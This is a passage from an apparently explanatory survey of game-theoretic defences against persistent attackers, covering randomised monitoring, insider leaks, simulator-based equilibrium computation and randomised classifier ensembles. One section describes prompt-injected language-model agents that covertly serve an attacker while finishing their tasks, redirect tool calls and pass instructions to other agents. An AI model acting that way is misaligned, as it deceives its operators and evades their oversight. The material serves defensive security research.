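A company that can't tell whether the gateway is worth 3 or 9 can compare how its options do in each case:

| Time the monitor spends at the store | Loss if the gateway is worth 3 | Loss if the gateway is worth 9 |
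|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Half | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The fair coin is a sensible compromise here, although it was a poor choice when the company knew its losses. It adds at most 1 to the company's loss under the correct mix, while the two-thirds mix can add 2.4. These figures assume the attacker knows the gateway's true value, which an APT may well have learned while studying the company.

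### Keeping the experts' disagreement

Companies often ask experts to rate risks as low, medium or high, and experts disagree. A software patch may be highly effective if it closes the hole the attacker planned to use, or useless if the attacker has already installed a backdoor. Averaging "high" and "low" to get "medium" would describe neither case.

*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022) preserves the experts' disagreement by assigning each combination of a defence and an attack route a probability distribution of losses, built from their ratings, instead of a single payoff. Its example is a network of three machines with eight routes by which an attacker could take over the last one. The defender's options include patching software, reinstalling machines, switching off services and training staff.

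To find a best response, the defender must be able to tell which of two loss distributions is better. Rass and colleagues compare the distributions' moments, where the *k*th moment is the average of the *k*th power of the loss. They prefer the distribution whose moments are smaller from some *k* onwards. High powers magnify large losses, so in effect they choose the defence with the smaller chance of the worst outcome and compare lesser losses only to break ties.

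The method has two main advantages. The company doesn't have to put a price on things like a damaged reputation. It also doesn't have to know the attacker's payoffs, because Rass and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum and assume the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. If the attacker wants something else, the equilibrium still limits the company's losses, as long as the distributions are right and the list of routes is complete.

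The rule also suits losses a company can't recover from. If the worst loss on the scale is the theft of a model's weights, the company first minimises the chance of that theft.

But the rule can be extremely cautious. Suppose that 20 experts rate two defences on a scale of losses from 1 to 5. For the first defence, 19 experts expect a loss of 1 and one expects a loss of 5, so the average is 1.2. For the second, all 20 expect a loss of 4. The rule ranks the second defence higher because its moments are smaller from the fourteenth onwards. One expert's high estimate, which may be wrong, therefore outweighs the estimates of the other 19.

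The method also treats each attack route as a single move, so the defender can't change its plan in response to an alert halfway along. Computing an equilibrium is also harder than in an ordinary zero-sum game. In such games, a standard method called fictitious play leads to an equilibrium by having each player repeatedly respond to the other's average past behaviour. The 2022 version, which corrects the 2017 paper by Rass and colleagues, warns that when payoffs are distributions, fictitious play can settle on something that isn't an equilibrium.

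### When the intruder can see the monitor

Even with an accurate model, the defence still depends on secrecy. Collins and colleagues compare Stackelberg games to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the two-asset example, the defender can make the probability 2/3 public but must keep the monitor's position secret, as it would a key.

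At an airport this is fairly easy. But an APT may already be inside the network that runs the monitor, where it might read the monitor's settings or notice which machine sends unusually detailed logs. The flow-tracking defence has a similar weakness. In the 2020 version, the attacker knows which data the system tags but not where the traps are, because the system creates them as it runs. An intruder with administrator privileges on the machine running the system might be able to find them.

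If the intruder can see which asset the monitor is guarding, the intruder simply attacks the other one. Two-thirds of the time this is the gateway, which costs 3, and one-third of the time it is the store, which costs 6. The expected loss is

2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4.

This is twice the loss when the draw is secret, and more than the 3 the company would lose by always guarding the store. When the intruder can see the monitor, randomising only leaves the more valuable asset open to attack some of the time.

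If the intruder sees the monitor with probability *s*, the company loses 2 + 2*s* by using the equilibrium mix. If it always guards the store, it loses 3 whether or not the intruder sees the monitor. The company should therefore keep the equilibrium mix if *s* is below one half, and always guard the store if *s* is above one half. No other mix does better in either case.

The company can also make the intruder's observations go out of date. Suppose it redraws the monitor's position at random every hour, and an attack takes long enough to still be under way at the next draw. If the monitor stops any attack it finds in progress, an intruder who has seen only the current position causes an expected loss of 2 again, because the next draw is still secret. This doesn't help against an attack that takes a few minutes or an intruder who can see every draw as it happens.

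Researchers who study security games call this problem information leakage. In 2015, Haifeng Xu and colleagues studied games in which the attacker may find out whether one target is guarded before choosing where to strike. The best defence then depends on more than how often each target is guarded, because one guard's position can reveal where the others are. They found that the best defence is hard to compute even in very simple games.

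For example, suppose two guards protect four targets, and each target needs a guard half the time. The defender could toss a coin and guard either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attacker who checks target 1 then knows where both guards are and always succeeds. The defender could instead choose at random from all six pairs of targets. If the attacker finds target 1 guarded, the other guard could be at any of the remaining three, so an attack on one of them succeeds two-thirds of the time. If target 1 is unguarded, the attacker can attack it and succeed, which makes the overall success rate 83%. If the attacker couldn't check a target first, both schedules would hold the success rate to 50%. A company with several monitors should therefore avoid schedules in which the monitors always move together.

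### Insiders

An employee who can read the monitoring schedule can leak it without hacking anything. *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2022) adds an insider as a third player to a game between an APT attacker and a defender. The attacker takes over the company's resources at a rate α and the defender recovers them at a rate β, so in the long run the attacker holds a share α/(α + β) of them. A malicious insider can sell the attacker information that helps it avoid detection.

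In their model, the malicious insider sells either everything or nothing. Selling everything is best if the square of the defender's share, minus a term for the risk of being caught, is more than 1/2. If that risk is negligible, the insider sells when the defender holds more than about 71% of the resources. With α = 0.2, raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the defender's share from 67% to 75%, so the insider starts selling. Chen and colleagues assume that an insider earns more from selling when the defender holds more. This is plausible because access to a well-defended company should fetch a higher price, but the threshold depends on the exact formula they chose.

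Chen and colleagues also consider careless insiders, such as an employee who falls for a phishing email. They find that malicious insiders cost the defender more, but that the defender should defend more actively against careless ones. If the defender doesn't know which kind it faces, they recommend a relatively high level of monitoring and defence. To fit careless insiders into the game, they have the company reward caution and punish risky behaviour, and assume that employees weigh these incentives before acting. This makes the result for careless insiders hard to rely on, because someone who clicks on a malicious link by mistake hasn't weighed the incentives.

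Their insider reduces the attacker's risk of detection in general but doesn't reveal a particular random draw. In the two-asset example, an insider who reports every draw raises *s* to 1 and the company's expected loss from 2 to 4. The insider could also be software. An attacker who takes over an AI agent with permission to read the monitor's settings can learn the draw just as they would from an employee. The company can reduce this risk by making each draw as late as possible and letting very few people or programs read it.

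## Equilibria computed in network simulators

Huang and Zhu took some of their payoffs from a simulated chemical plant, but researchers can also simulate the whole contest between attacker and defender. A network simulator imitates an organisation's machines, their software flaws and the work they do, and lets an attacking program and a defending program act on them. The modeller still has to put a value on a compromised machine, but the simulator works out how often the attacker compromises one.

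A strategy in such a game is a policy, a rule for what a player does in every situation. It is usually a trained neural network. Researchers cannot list every possible policy, so they start with a few and add more.

### Growing a game from a few policies

The standard method is called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed it in 2017. It works like this:

1. Choose a few policies for each side, such as acting at random or doing nothing.
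2. Run the simulator many times for every pair of policies and average the results. This gives a payoff table.
3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which is a mix of policies for each side.
4. For each side, train a new policy that does as well as possible against the other side's mix. This step usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that pay.
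5. Add the new policies to the table and go back to step 2. Stop when neither new policy does better than the current mix.

In the two-asset example, suppose the company starts with only the policy of guarding the store, and the attacker with only the policy of striking it. The table has one entry, a loss of 0. The attacker's best response is to strike the gateway, so that policy goes into the table. The attacker now always strikes the gateway, and the company's best response is to guard the gateway. With both policies for each side in the table, the solution is the equilibrium from the first section, in which the monitor guards the store two-thirds of the time. Neither side can find a better policy, so the process stops.

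In a simulated network, the company would draw one of its trained policies at random, according to the computed probabilities, and use it to run the defence.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) attributes most of the computing time to filling in the payoff table. Solving the table takes milliseconds, but each entry requires many simulator runs. Doubling the number of policies on each side from ten to twenty raises the number of entries from 100 to 400.

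### Volt Typhoon in CyGym

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that has been breaking into critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021, according to US agencies. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) presents a simulator and uses a version of PSRO to study a small network under this kind of attack.

The network starts with ten machines and the game lasts 30 steps. Three are domain controllers, which manage accounts for the whole network, and an attacker who captures one succeeds with every later exploit. To represent an intruder who is already inside, 40% of the machines start compromised, and the attacker permanently owns five more that connect from outside. The defender sees how each machine is configured and how unusual its traffic looks, but not whether the attacker controls it. The defender can scan, clean or upgrade machines, block connections,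 or restore the network from a saved copy. Most of these actions interrupt work, which has a value in the game.

Lanier and Vorobeychik compared the equilibrium defence with some simple alternatives. These are the average payoffs against the equilibrium attacker:

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mix | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| No defence | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 days | −442.2 | 840 |

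The equilibrium defence was the best of the three for the defender. But the attacker earned slightly more against it than against no defence, and much more than against the fixed routine. This can happen because the game is general-sum. The routine hampered the attacker but also destroyed a lot of work, and the equilibrium defence balances these two effects. The most successful attacker against the routine acted at random and earned only 1,044, so a defender who cared mainly about keeping the attacker out might prefer the routine.

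The attacker's head start also mattered greatly. An attacker that did nothing earned 971 against the equilibrium defence, presumably from machines it already controlled.

The defence changed with the payoffs in ways that make economic sense but might alarm a security team. When work became more valuable, the defender scanned less often, because scanning interrupted it. When the penalty for defensive actions was high enough, the defender stopped defending. In larger networks the attacker compromised more machines, yet the defender scanned less, because each scan covered a smaller share of the network. An AI company using such a simulator would have to assign a very high value to the machine holding its model weights, or the computed strategy could leave that machine undefended.

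### Which errors in the table matter

A payoff estimated from a limited number of runs will be slightly wrong. Karl Tuyls and colleagues had proved that if every entry in the table is within τ of its true value, the computed equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 2τ in the true game. The factor of two arises because the table may overstate the value of the computed mix by τ and understate the value of some alternative by τ.

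One badly estimated entry can make this bound useless, even if it concerns a policy that the opponent almost never plays. Lanier and colleagues therefore weight each error by how often it matters. Write *q*(*j*) for the probability that the attacker plays policy *j*, and *e*(*i*, *j*) for the size of the error in the defender's payoff when policy *i* meets policy *j*. The most that the defender could gain by changing strategy is then

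2 × the largest value, over the defender's policies *i*, of [the sum over *j* of *q*(*j*) × *e*(*i*, *j*)].

The attacker's bound has the same form with the roles exchanged. Suppose the only error in the defender's payoffs is 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it occurs against a policy that the attacker plays with probability 5%. The old bound is 0.8, while the new one is 2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Lanier and colleagues also prove a tighter version of the bound that counts only errors in the harmful direction. Over 240 test runs, the new bound overestimated the true exploitability by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the old one.

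The same reasoning shows which entries are worth simulating. In one test game, each side had 21 policies, so the table had 441 entries. Each equilibrium mix used only two policies, so only 80 entries could affect the equilibrium's exploitability. In Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields, the mixes used 12 policies each and 360 entries mattered. Lanier and colleagues' method simulates the entries that seem to matter most and predicts the others from the results so far.

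Over twelve rounds of PSRO, the method used about a third of the simulator runs needed to fill in the whole table. In the first game, it reached an exploitability of 0.024, compared with 0.036 for the full table, a difference that could be due to chance. In Colonel Blotto, the full table did better, reaching 0.045 compared with the method's 0.082.

The tighter bounds depend on the true payoffs, so an analyst with a real network cannot compute them. Lanier and colleagues offer a certificate that requires only the simulated payoffs. For every entry that nobody has simulated, the certificate assumes that a player who switched to that entry would get the highest possible payoff. It was correct in all 48 test runs but very loose. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it guaranteed an exploitability of at most about 0.94 in the simpler games, which is almost worthless, and 0.52 in Colonel Blotto. The true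 averages were between 0.017 and 0.062.

More runs would tighten the guarantee, but in the simpler games, getting it to 0.05 would take 32,640 runs, about 18 times as many as the researchers used to fill in the whole table. Proving that a mix is good therefore takes far more runs than finding it.

### A network of language-model agents

Lanier and colleagues also adapted CyGym to a network of AI agents built on language models. After a successful prompt injection, an agent pursues the attacker's goal but still completes its own task, so the defender has little to notice. The attacker can instead redirect one of the agent's tool calls, which does more damage but is easier to detect. A subverted agent can pass the attacker's instructions on to other agents that read its output.

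The defender can audit an agent, but the result is unreliable. The defender can also give the agent a fresh prompt, reset it, which erases its working history, or cut it off from the other agents. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe the agents to find out which ones it still controls. These moves are more varied and realistic than a monitor's choice between two assets.

In the main test, each side had seven policies. The researchers already had 36 of the 49 payoffs and could choose which of the remaining 13 to simulate. Their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one of the 13, while a version that chose entries at random needed four.

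This is evidence that the method saves computation, but it is little help in deciding how to protect real agents. The simulator represents an agent's behaviour as either benign or malicious and apparently runs no language model. A real agent might follow only part of an injected instruction, or resist many wordings of it and then obey another.

### What low exploitability certifies

Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability in that test against the same seven policies per side. An exploitability of zero would mean that neither side could gain by switching to another of its seven policies or any mix of them, but an attacker policy outside those seven might still do much better.

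PSRO does look for an eighth policy, because it keeps training new attackers, but training can miss a good attack. In CyGym, the search rates the attacker's options on one machine at a time and then combines the best ones. As Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge, it can overlook two machines that are of little use separately but valuable together. A better attack may therefore still exist when training stops finding improvements.

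A similar problem affects the choice of which payoffs to simulate. Lanier and colleagues summarise each policy by its behaviour in a few test situations. They prove that a fixed selection rule based only on these summaries and past results can overlook a strong attacker policy that behaves like a weak one in the test situations. Their method therefore picks some of the payoffs to simulate at random.

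Exploitability also measures only what a player could gain by changing its policy. An attacker may do the defender far more harm by switching to a policy that is no better for the attacker, as in the three-target example from the first section.

The largest gap is between the simulator and the real network. Lanier and colleagues point out that their bound holds whatever causes the errors in the payoff table, so in principle it also covers errors from an inaccurate simulator. They leave that case aside, and an analyst applying the bound to it would need to know how large those errors were. The bound cannot cover a route that the simulator lacks, because the table has no entry for it.

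Suppose the company in the two-asset example has forgotten about a build server, from which an intruder could both copy the weights and tamper with the next model. An attack there causes a loss of 10 however much time the monitor spends at the store, because the monitor never visits the server. The company still computes an exploitability of exactly zero, since its game omits the server.

If the company had listed the server, and the monitor could guard it, the equilibrium would put the monitor there 62.5% of the time and at the store the rest of the time, for an expected loss of 3.75. Knowing about the route therefore reduces the expected loss much more here than choosing the right probabilities for the other two assets.

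### Planning for a zero-day

A defender is most likely to leave zero-days off the list of attacks, because they exploit flaws it doesn't yet know about. Lanier and Vorobeychik try to include them in the game. Both players know a probability distribution over the exploits that might exist, but only the attacker knows which one it has until it uses it. The defender looks for a policy that does well on average over the possible exploits.

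Suppose, for example, that the company knows the build server could be a target but isn't sure whether the attacker has found a way in. If the chance that the attacker has a way in is below one in six, the monitor should ignore the server and keep to the original mix. If the chance is one in four, the monitor should split its time equally between the server and the store and leave the gateway unguarded, which reduces the expected loss from 4 to 3.5. Above three in eight, the company should act as if the attacker certainly had a way in.

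In the CyGym experiment, the attacker had one ordinary exploit and one zero-day. Against the equilibrium attacker, the equilibrium defence scored −32.4, compared with −73.2 for random actions and −108.4 for no defence. (The researchers gave work only a hundredth of its earlier weight, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.)

They also varied the number of possible zero-day exploits. When ten flaws were spread over more possible exploits, the attacker did worse, because its single exploit worked on fewer machines. When the number of flaws grew along with the number of possible exploits, the attacker did better. In both cases, telling the defender which exploit the attacker had was most valuable when there were few possible exploits.

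Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that it is reasonable to assume both players know the distribution, since they can treat all possible exploits as equally likely. But someone still has to describe the possible exploits. In CyGym, an exploit works on machines with certain software and gives the attacker control of them. This description fits a new flaw in a familiar program well, but it may not fit a new kind of attack. For example, a simulator written before anyone had thought of prompt injection would have given it no probability. The method handles zero-days that resemble known exploits, as many real ones probably do, but it only partly relaxes the assumption of known moves.

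### Unfamiliar attackers and networks

A trained defence might still cope with attacks that it never met in training. *PoolFlip* tests this in a version of FlipIt in which players can also give up some payoff to check who controls the resource. The most successful defender trained against five scripted attackers, practising more often against those that tended to keep it from holding the resource half the time. Against seven new attackers, it earned 32.3 on average, while a defender trained on one attacker after another earned 14.2.

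The new attackers, however, were versions of the old ones with different timing. Even so, defenders did poorly against some of them. The best defender scored 27.1 against an attacker that struck in bursts of three, but only 4.2 when the bursts were twice as long. A defender trained to hold the resource at least 70% of the time scored −12.4 against the longer bursts. The researchers left to future work whether their training converges to an equilibrium.

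In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) ran a harsher test by slightly changing the network after training their defenders. They had entered six defenders in a public competition to protect a simulated office network, and the best came second with a score of −57, where zero is perfect and a defender that did nothing scored −3,112. When they swapped two servers that ran different operating systems, its score fell to −172 because the decoys it had learned to place on each server no longer fitted. When they instead added some connections that the attacker could use, a more likely error in a real company's records than a swapped server, the score fell only to −71.

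Another test used a new attacker, which wasted turns by attacking machines it already controlled. Simple defences did better against it than against the original attacker. Five of the six trained defenders did between 11% and 65% worse, though they still beat the simple defences easily. The new attacker also tried to retake machines it had lost, a tactic the trained defenders had never seen.

These defenders had trained against fixed attackers, without computing equilibria, so PSRO's growing set of opponents might have made them more robust. Later designs also cope better with new networks. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, used a single trained agent to defend parts of a network with different sizes and layouts, without retraining it. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025)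 reports a defender that could protect networks it had never seen against attackers with new behaviour. According to *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), recent studies have varied the network's structure or size to test whether training carries over, and have found that policies built for a single layout are brittle.

Progress against new attackers is harder to judge. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) trained a defender against one of the competition's two active attackers and tested it on the other. It didn't test other attackers because new ones are difficult to design. A simulated attacker can combine its moves in unfamiliar ways but, unlike an APT, it can't make a move that nobody has programmed.

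### Learning after deployment

A company can update its defence by adding each newly discovered exploit to its simulator and retraining, or it can let the defence update itself as evidence comes in. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the second approach in a game against an APT.

The attacker tries to compromise more and more servers, while the defender decides when to interrupt service and recover them all. The defender sees only the alerts from an intrusion detection system. It has a set of candidate models of the game, which may not include the true one, and a probability for each. At every step it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, samples a model according to them, and uses that model to plan a few moves ahead.

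Hammar and colleagues prove that if the true situation stays fixed, the defender's beliefs concentrate on the candidate models that best predict its observations. They also prove that if both sides' play settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs and limited planning, and its beliefs fit the evidence as well as any candidate model can. The authors don't prove that play will settle. The result also requires at least one candidate model to allow for anything the defender might observe.

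The simulations used alerts recorded during ten types of attack on a software copy of a 64-server network. In one test, every attack on a server succeeded, but the defender considered only success rates of up to 80%. Its beliefs concentrated on the best-fitting rate it considered, apparently 80%. This is sensible and much better than keeping a bad guess, but more evidence can't remove the error when the true rate isn't among the candidates. In the tests that measured this, the defender's costs rose with the size of its error.

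In all their scenarios, the defender was wrong or uncertain about a number, such as the attack's success rate, the number of clients or how far ahead the attacker planned. The attacker always had the same two options, compromising servers or waiting. The work therefore shows that learning can correct wrong numbers, but it does not test whether learning can discover a new kind of attack.

Retraining can deal with a new attack once someone has noticed it. Suppose the company learns about the build server from the first attack on it and then switches to the correct mix. Over 50 attacks, it loses 10 on the first and an average of 3.75 on each of the rest. That is about 3.88 per attack, only slightly more than the 3.75 it would average if it had known about the server from the start. But if the first attack takes the weights, the company learns about the route too late to keep them secret. If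 the intruder copies them without setting off an alert, the evidence still fits the old model, and the company has no reason to retrain.

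## Randomised image classifiers

In a network simulator, the attacker can only make moves that somebody has programmed. Researchers who study image classifiers can describe the attacker's moves more completely, because they let the attacker make any small change to an image. They have proved that the resulting game has a mixed equilibrium, even though the classifier's behaviour comes from training and nobody can list its failures in advance. They have also built defences on this idea and then attacked them.

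### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. The attacker might change a photograph of a dog in ways nobody can see, so that the classifier confidently labels it a cat.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the usual rule lets the attacker change each number by up to 8. That leaves up to 17 choices for each number, so no computer can check all the combinations. Attackers work out which small changes would increase the classifier's error fastest, make them, and repeat. The standard version of this attack is projected gradient descent.

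Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, trained an ordinary classifier that labelled 88% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but none of those an attacker had altered. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks its own classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered images. This raised accuracy under attack to 42% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 83%.

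Pinot and colleagues also proved that no single classifier and single attack are best responses to each other, assuming the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering an image and so does it only when it helps. This means adversarial training can never reach a stable outcome, because once the defender has trained against one attack, a different attack works better. In the two-asset example, the attacker similarly goes to the gateway once the monitor settles at the store. Pinot and colleagues therefore proposed keeping several classifiers and picking one at random for each image.

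Researchers measure such defences by their adversarial risk, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong when the attacker alters each one as harmfully as the rule allows. With a randomised classifier, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw, and the risk is an average over the draws.

### An example with three points

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which each input is a point on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and are labelled "minus". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter are at 1, and these are labelled "plus". The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

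The defender has two classifiers. The left one labels inputs below −1/2 as plus, the right one labels inputs above 1/2 as plus, and each labels all its other inputs as minus. Without an attack, each gets a quarter of the inputs wrong, because it labels the plus inputs on the far side as minus.

If the defender uses either classifier alone, an attacker can make it mislabel every input. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and the inputs at −1 to 0. The classifier then mislabels both groups, and it already mislabelled the inputs at 1 before the attack.

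Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still move the plus inputs to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But it has to move each input at 0 either to the left, which fools only the left classifier, or to the right, which fools only the right one. Either way, it succeeds half the time. The adversarial risk is therefore

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4,

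down from 1. If the attacker always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the defender could use the left classifier all the time and cut the risk to 1/2. The attacker prevents this by tossing a coin too, and the two coin tosses form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

However, this is an equilibrium only if the defender must use these two classifiers. A classifier that labels every input minus is wrong half the time whatever the attacker does, so its adversarial risk is 1/2. That is lower than the risk of the mixture, which is itself lower than the risk of either original classifier alone. No classifier can do better than 1/2, since the attacker can move every input to 0 and make them all look the same.

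### A proof and what it leaves to compute

Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many moves, but there are infinitely many possible classifiers and alterations. Meunier and colleagues prove a similar result for this game under mild conditions on how it scores errors. The lowest adversarial risk that a randomised classifier can approach equals the highest risk that an attacker, who may also randomise, can force without seeing the classifier, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore exist, and the defender's mix can come arbitrarily close to the best possible risk. If the defender chooses from a finite set of classifiers, there is an exact equilibrium.

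This is a strong result for a learned system. The theorem covers every alteration within the limit, so the defender doesn't have to know which images its classifiers fail on. It does not cover alterations that exceed the limit, such as a sticker on a road sign.

The theorem also doesn't tell the defender how to find the mix. Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm for a finite set of classifiers. It starts with equal probabilities, finds the attacker's best response, shifts probability towards the classifiers that withstood it better, and repeats. With *L* classifiers and *T* rounds, the best mix it finds has a risk within

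2δ + 2√*L* ÷ √*T*

of the lowest possible. Here δ is the error in the attacker's best response, measured by how much its effect on any one classifier differs from that of the true best response. With two classifiers and 800 rounds, the second term is 0.1, and more rounds would reduce it further. No number of rounds reduces 2δ, however. Finding the exact best response is usually NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. The defender has to use the best attack it has, without knowing how large δ is.

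Meunier and colleagues adapted the algorithm to train mixtures of up to four neural networks on CIFAR-10. These mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but a mixture of four took about twelve times as long to train. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, point out that this method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. They designed a method that provably converges to one in an idealised, continuous-time form. The version that runs on a computer only approximates this form, because it takes separate steps and samples the attacks.

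### A defence that failed against a better attack

Pinot and colleagues had already tested a simpler mixture. They adversarially trained one classifier, attacked it, and trained a second on the altered images. For each new image, the defence used the first classifier with probability 80% and the second with probability 20%. They reasoned that an alteration that fooled one would usually fail against the other.

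With this method, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it was 0.40 compared with 0.26. The test seemed demanding, since the attack used both classifiers and their exact probabilities and ran for five times as many steps as the training attack. Pinot and colleagues nevertheless warned that the method came with no guarantee and that "better attacks always exist".

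Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found one. They noticed that the earlier attack tried to increase the average of the two classifiers' losses, where a loss is a smooth measure of how wrong a classifier is. This can make the attack fool neither classifier when it could have fooled one. Suppose the attacker can fool classifier A by moving an image 0.9 units north or classifier B by moving it 0.9 units east, but can move it at most 1 unit in total. Moving it 1 unit north or 1 unit east would fool one classifier. But if the defender uses both equally often, the average loss may rise fastest to the north-east. Moving the image 1 unit that way takes it only 0.71 units north and 0.71 units east, which fools neither.

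Giving the old attack more computing power did not solve this problem. The attack did slightly worse when Dbouk and Shanbhag restarted it from ten random points and kept the result with the highest average loss.

Their own attack takes the classifiers in turn, starting with the one the defender uses most. It looks for a change to the image that fools that classifier, combines it with the changes made so far, and keeps the combination unless it makes the ensemble more accurate. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

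| Dataset | Single robust classifier | Random ensemble, old attack | Random ensemble, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the new attack, the ensemble did worse than the single robust classifier in all 16 comparisons, which covered five kinds of network and four datasets. The defender would have done best to use the robust classifier every time.

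The original test had not found the attacker's best response. A minimax guarantee covers every attack in the game, but testing one attack shows only that the defender's worst-case loss is at least the loss measured.

The ensemble's true accuracy could be even lower than the new figure of 40.7%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for simple linear classifiers that all label an input correctly, their attack finds a harmful alteration whenever one exists, but they do not prove that it finds the most harmful one. An APT is likely to be an adaptive attacker, which designs its attack after studying the particular defence, and it can keep looking for a better attack long after the defender has finished testing.

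### When mixing two classifiers helps

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it pays to mix two classifiers, A and B. They divide the inputs into five groups according to what the attacker can do to them:

| What the attacker can do to the input | Share of inputs | Success rate against a fair coin |
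|---|---|---|
| Fool either classifier, but never both with one alteration | *r* | 1/2 |
| Fool both with one alteration | *t* | 1 |
| Fool only A | *a* | 1/2 |
| Fool only B | *b* | 1/2 |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

The adversarial risk of A alone is *r* + *t* + *a*, and that of B alone is *r* + *t* + *b*. If the defender tosses a fair coin, the risk is *r*/2 + *t* + *a*/2 + *b*/2, which equals

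(risk of A + risk of B − *r*) ÷ 2.

Choosing between the two classifiers with a fair coin gives a lower risk than using the better one alone exactly when *r* is greater than the difference between their risks. Otherwise the defender can do no better than to use the better classifier alone. No other probability beats both options, so the defender only has to choose between these two.

Suppose both classifiers have a risk of 0.5 and *r* is 0.2. Mixing them reduces the risk to (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. In the three-point example, both risks are 1 and *r* is 1/2, the share of inputs at 0, so the formula correctly gives 3/4.

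Now suppose A has a risk of 0.5 and B has a risk of 1. Mixing would help only if *r* were greater than 0.5. But the attacker can fool A on every input in that group, so *r* can't exceed A's risk of 0.5, and mixing can't help. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Pinot and colleagues' defence had this flaw, since its partner classifier had no resistance of its own to attacks.

Even with two equally robust classifiers, *r* tends to be small because attacks transfer. An alteration that fools one classifier often fools another trained for the same task, which puts the input in group *t* instead of group *r*. If both risks are 0.5 and a single alteration never fools both classifiers, *r* is 0.5 and mixing halves the risk to 0.25. If *r* is only 0.02, mixing reduces the risk to 0.49.

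A defender can easily underestimate this problem by testing each attack on one classifier at a time. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on images altered to fool one of the others, so attacks seemed to transfer poorly. If no alteration could fool two networks at once, picking one at random should have kept accuracy around 60%. The new attack cut it to 15%. For most images, then, some alteration could fool several networks at once, even though attacks designed for a single network rarely produced it.

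### Better ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theorem to design a better training method, BARRE. It trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, including that network, so that it is robust too. It then recalculates the probabilities. With five small networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 42.0% to 47.4%.

This is a real improvement, but most of it doesn't depend on the new method. Five networks given ordinary adversarial training from different random starts reached 45.8%. The new method also falls far short of the theoretical limit. If all five networks had been as robust as the first, which had a risk of 58%, an ideal ensemble could have reduced the risk to a fifth of that, or about 12%. The actual risk was about 53%. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge the gap, and transfer probably explains much of it.

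The gain also doesn't seem to come from hiding the choice of network from the attacker. A conventional ensemble has no such choice to hide, because it runs every network on every image and combines their outputs. Yet with four larger networks, a conventional ensemble and a BARRE ensemble both reached an accuracy of about 52%. The BARRE ensemble used only a quarter of the computing power per image, since it ran one randomly chosen network instead of all four. That may be a good reason to use it, but the reason for randomising checkpoints is different.

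*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) makes a theoretical case for ensembles that vote. If an attack fools each model independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, an attack that fools each of five models with probability 0.3 fools a majority about 16% of the time. But an attacker who knows all the models can look for alterations that fool several at once, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did, so the models' failures may be far from independent. The paper also gives a bound for models whose failures are correlated.

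Randomising may be more useful when people alter their own data to get a better decision, as a loan applicant might. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best deterministic one in this setting. It also warns that regulations may restrict randomised classifiers in some applications.

### What a secret draw is worth

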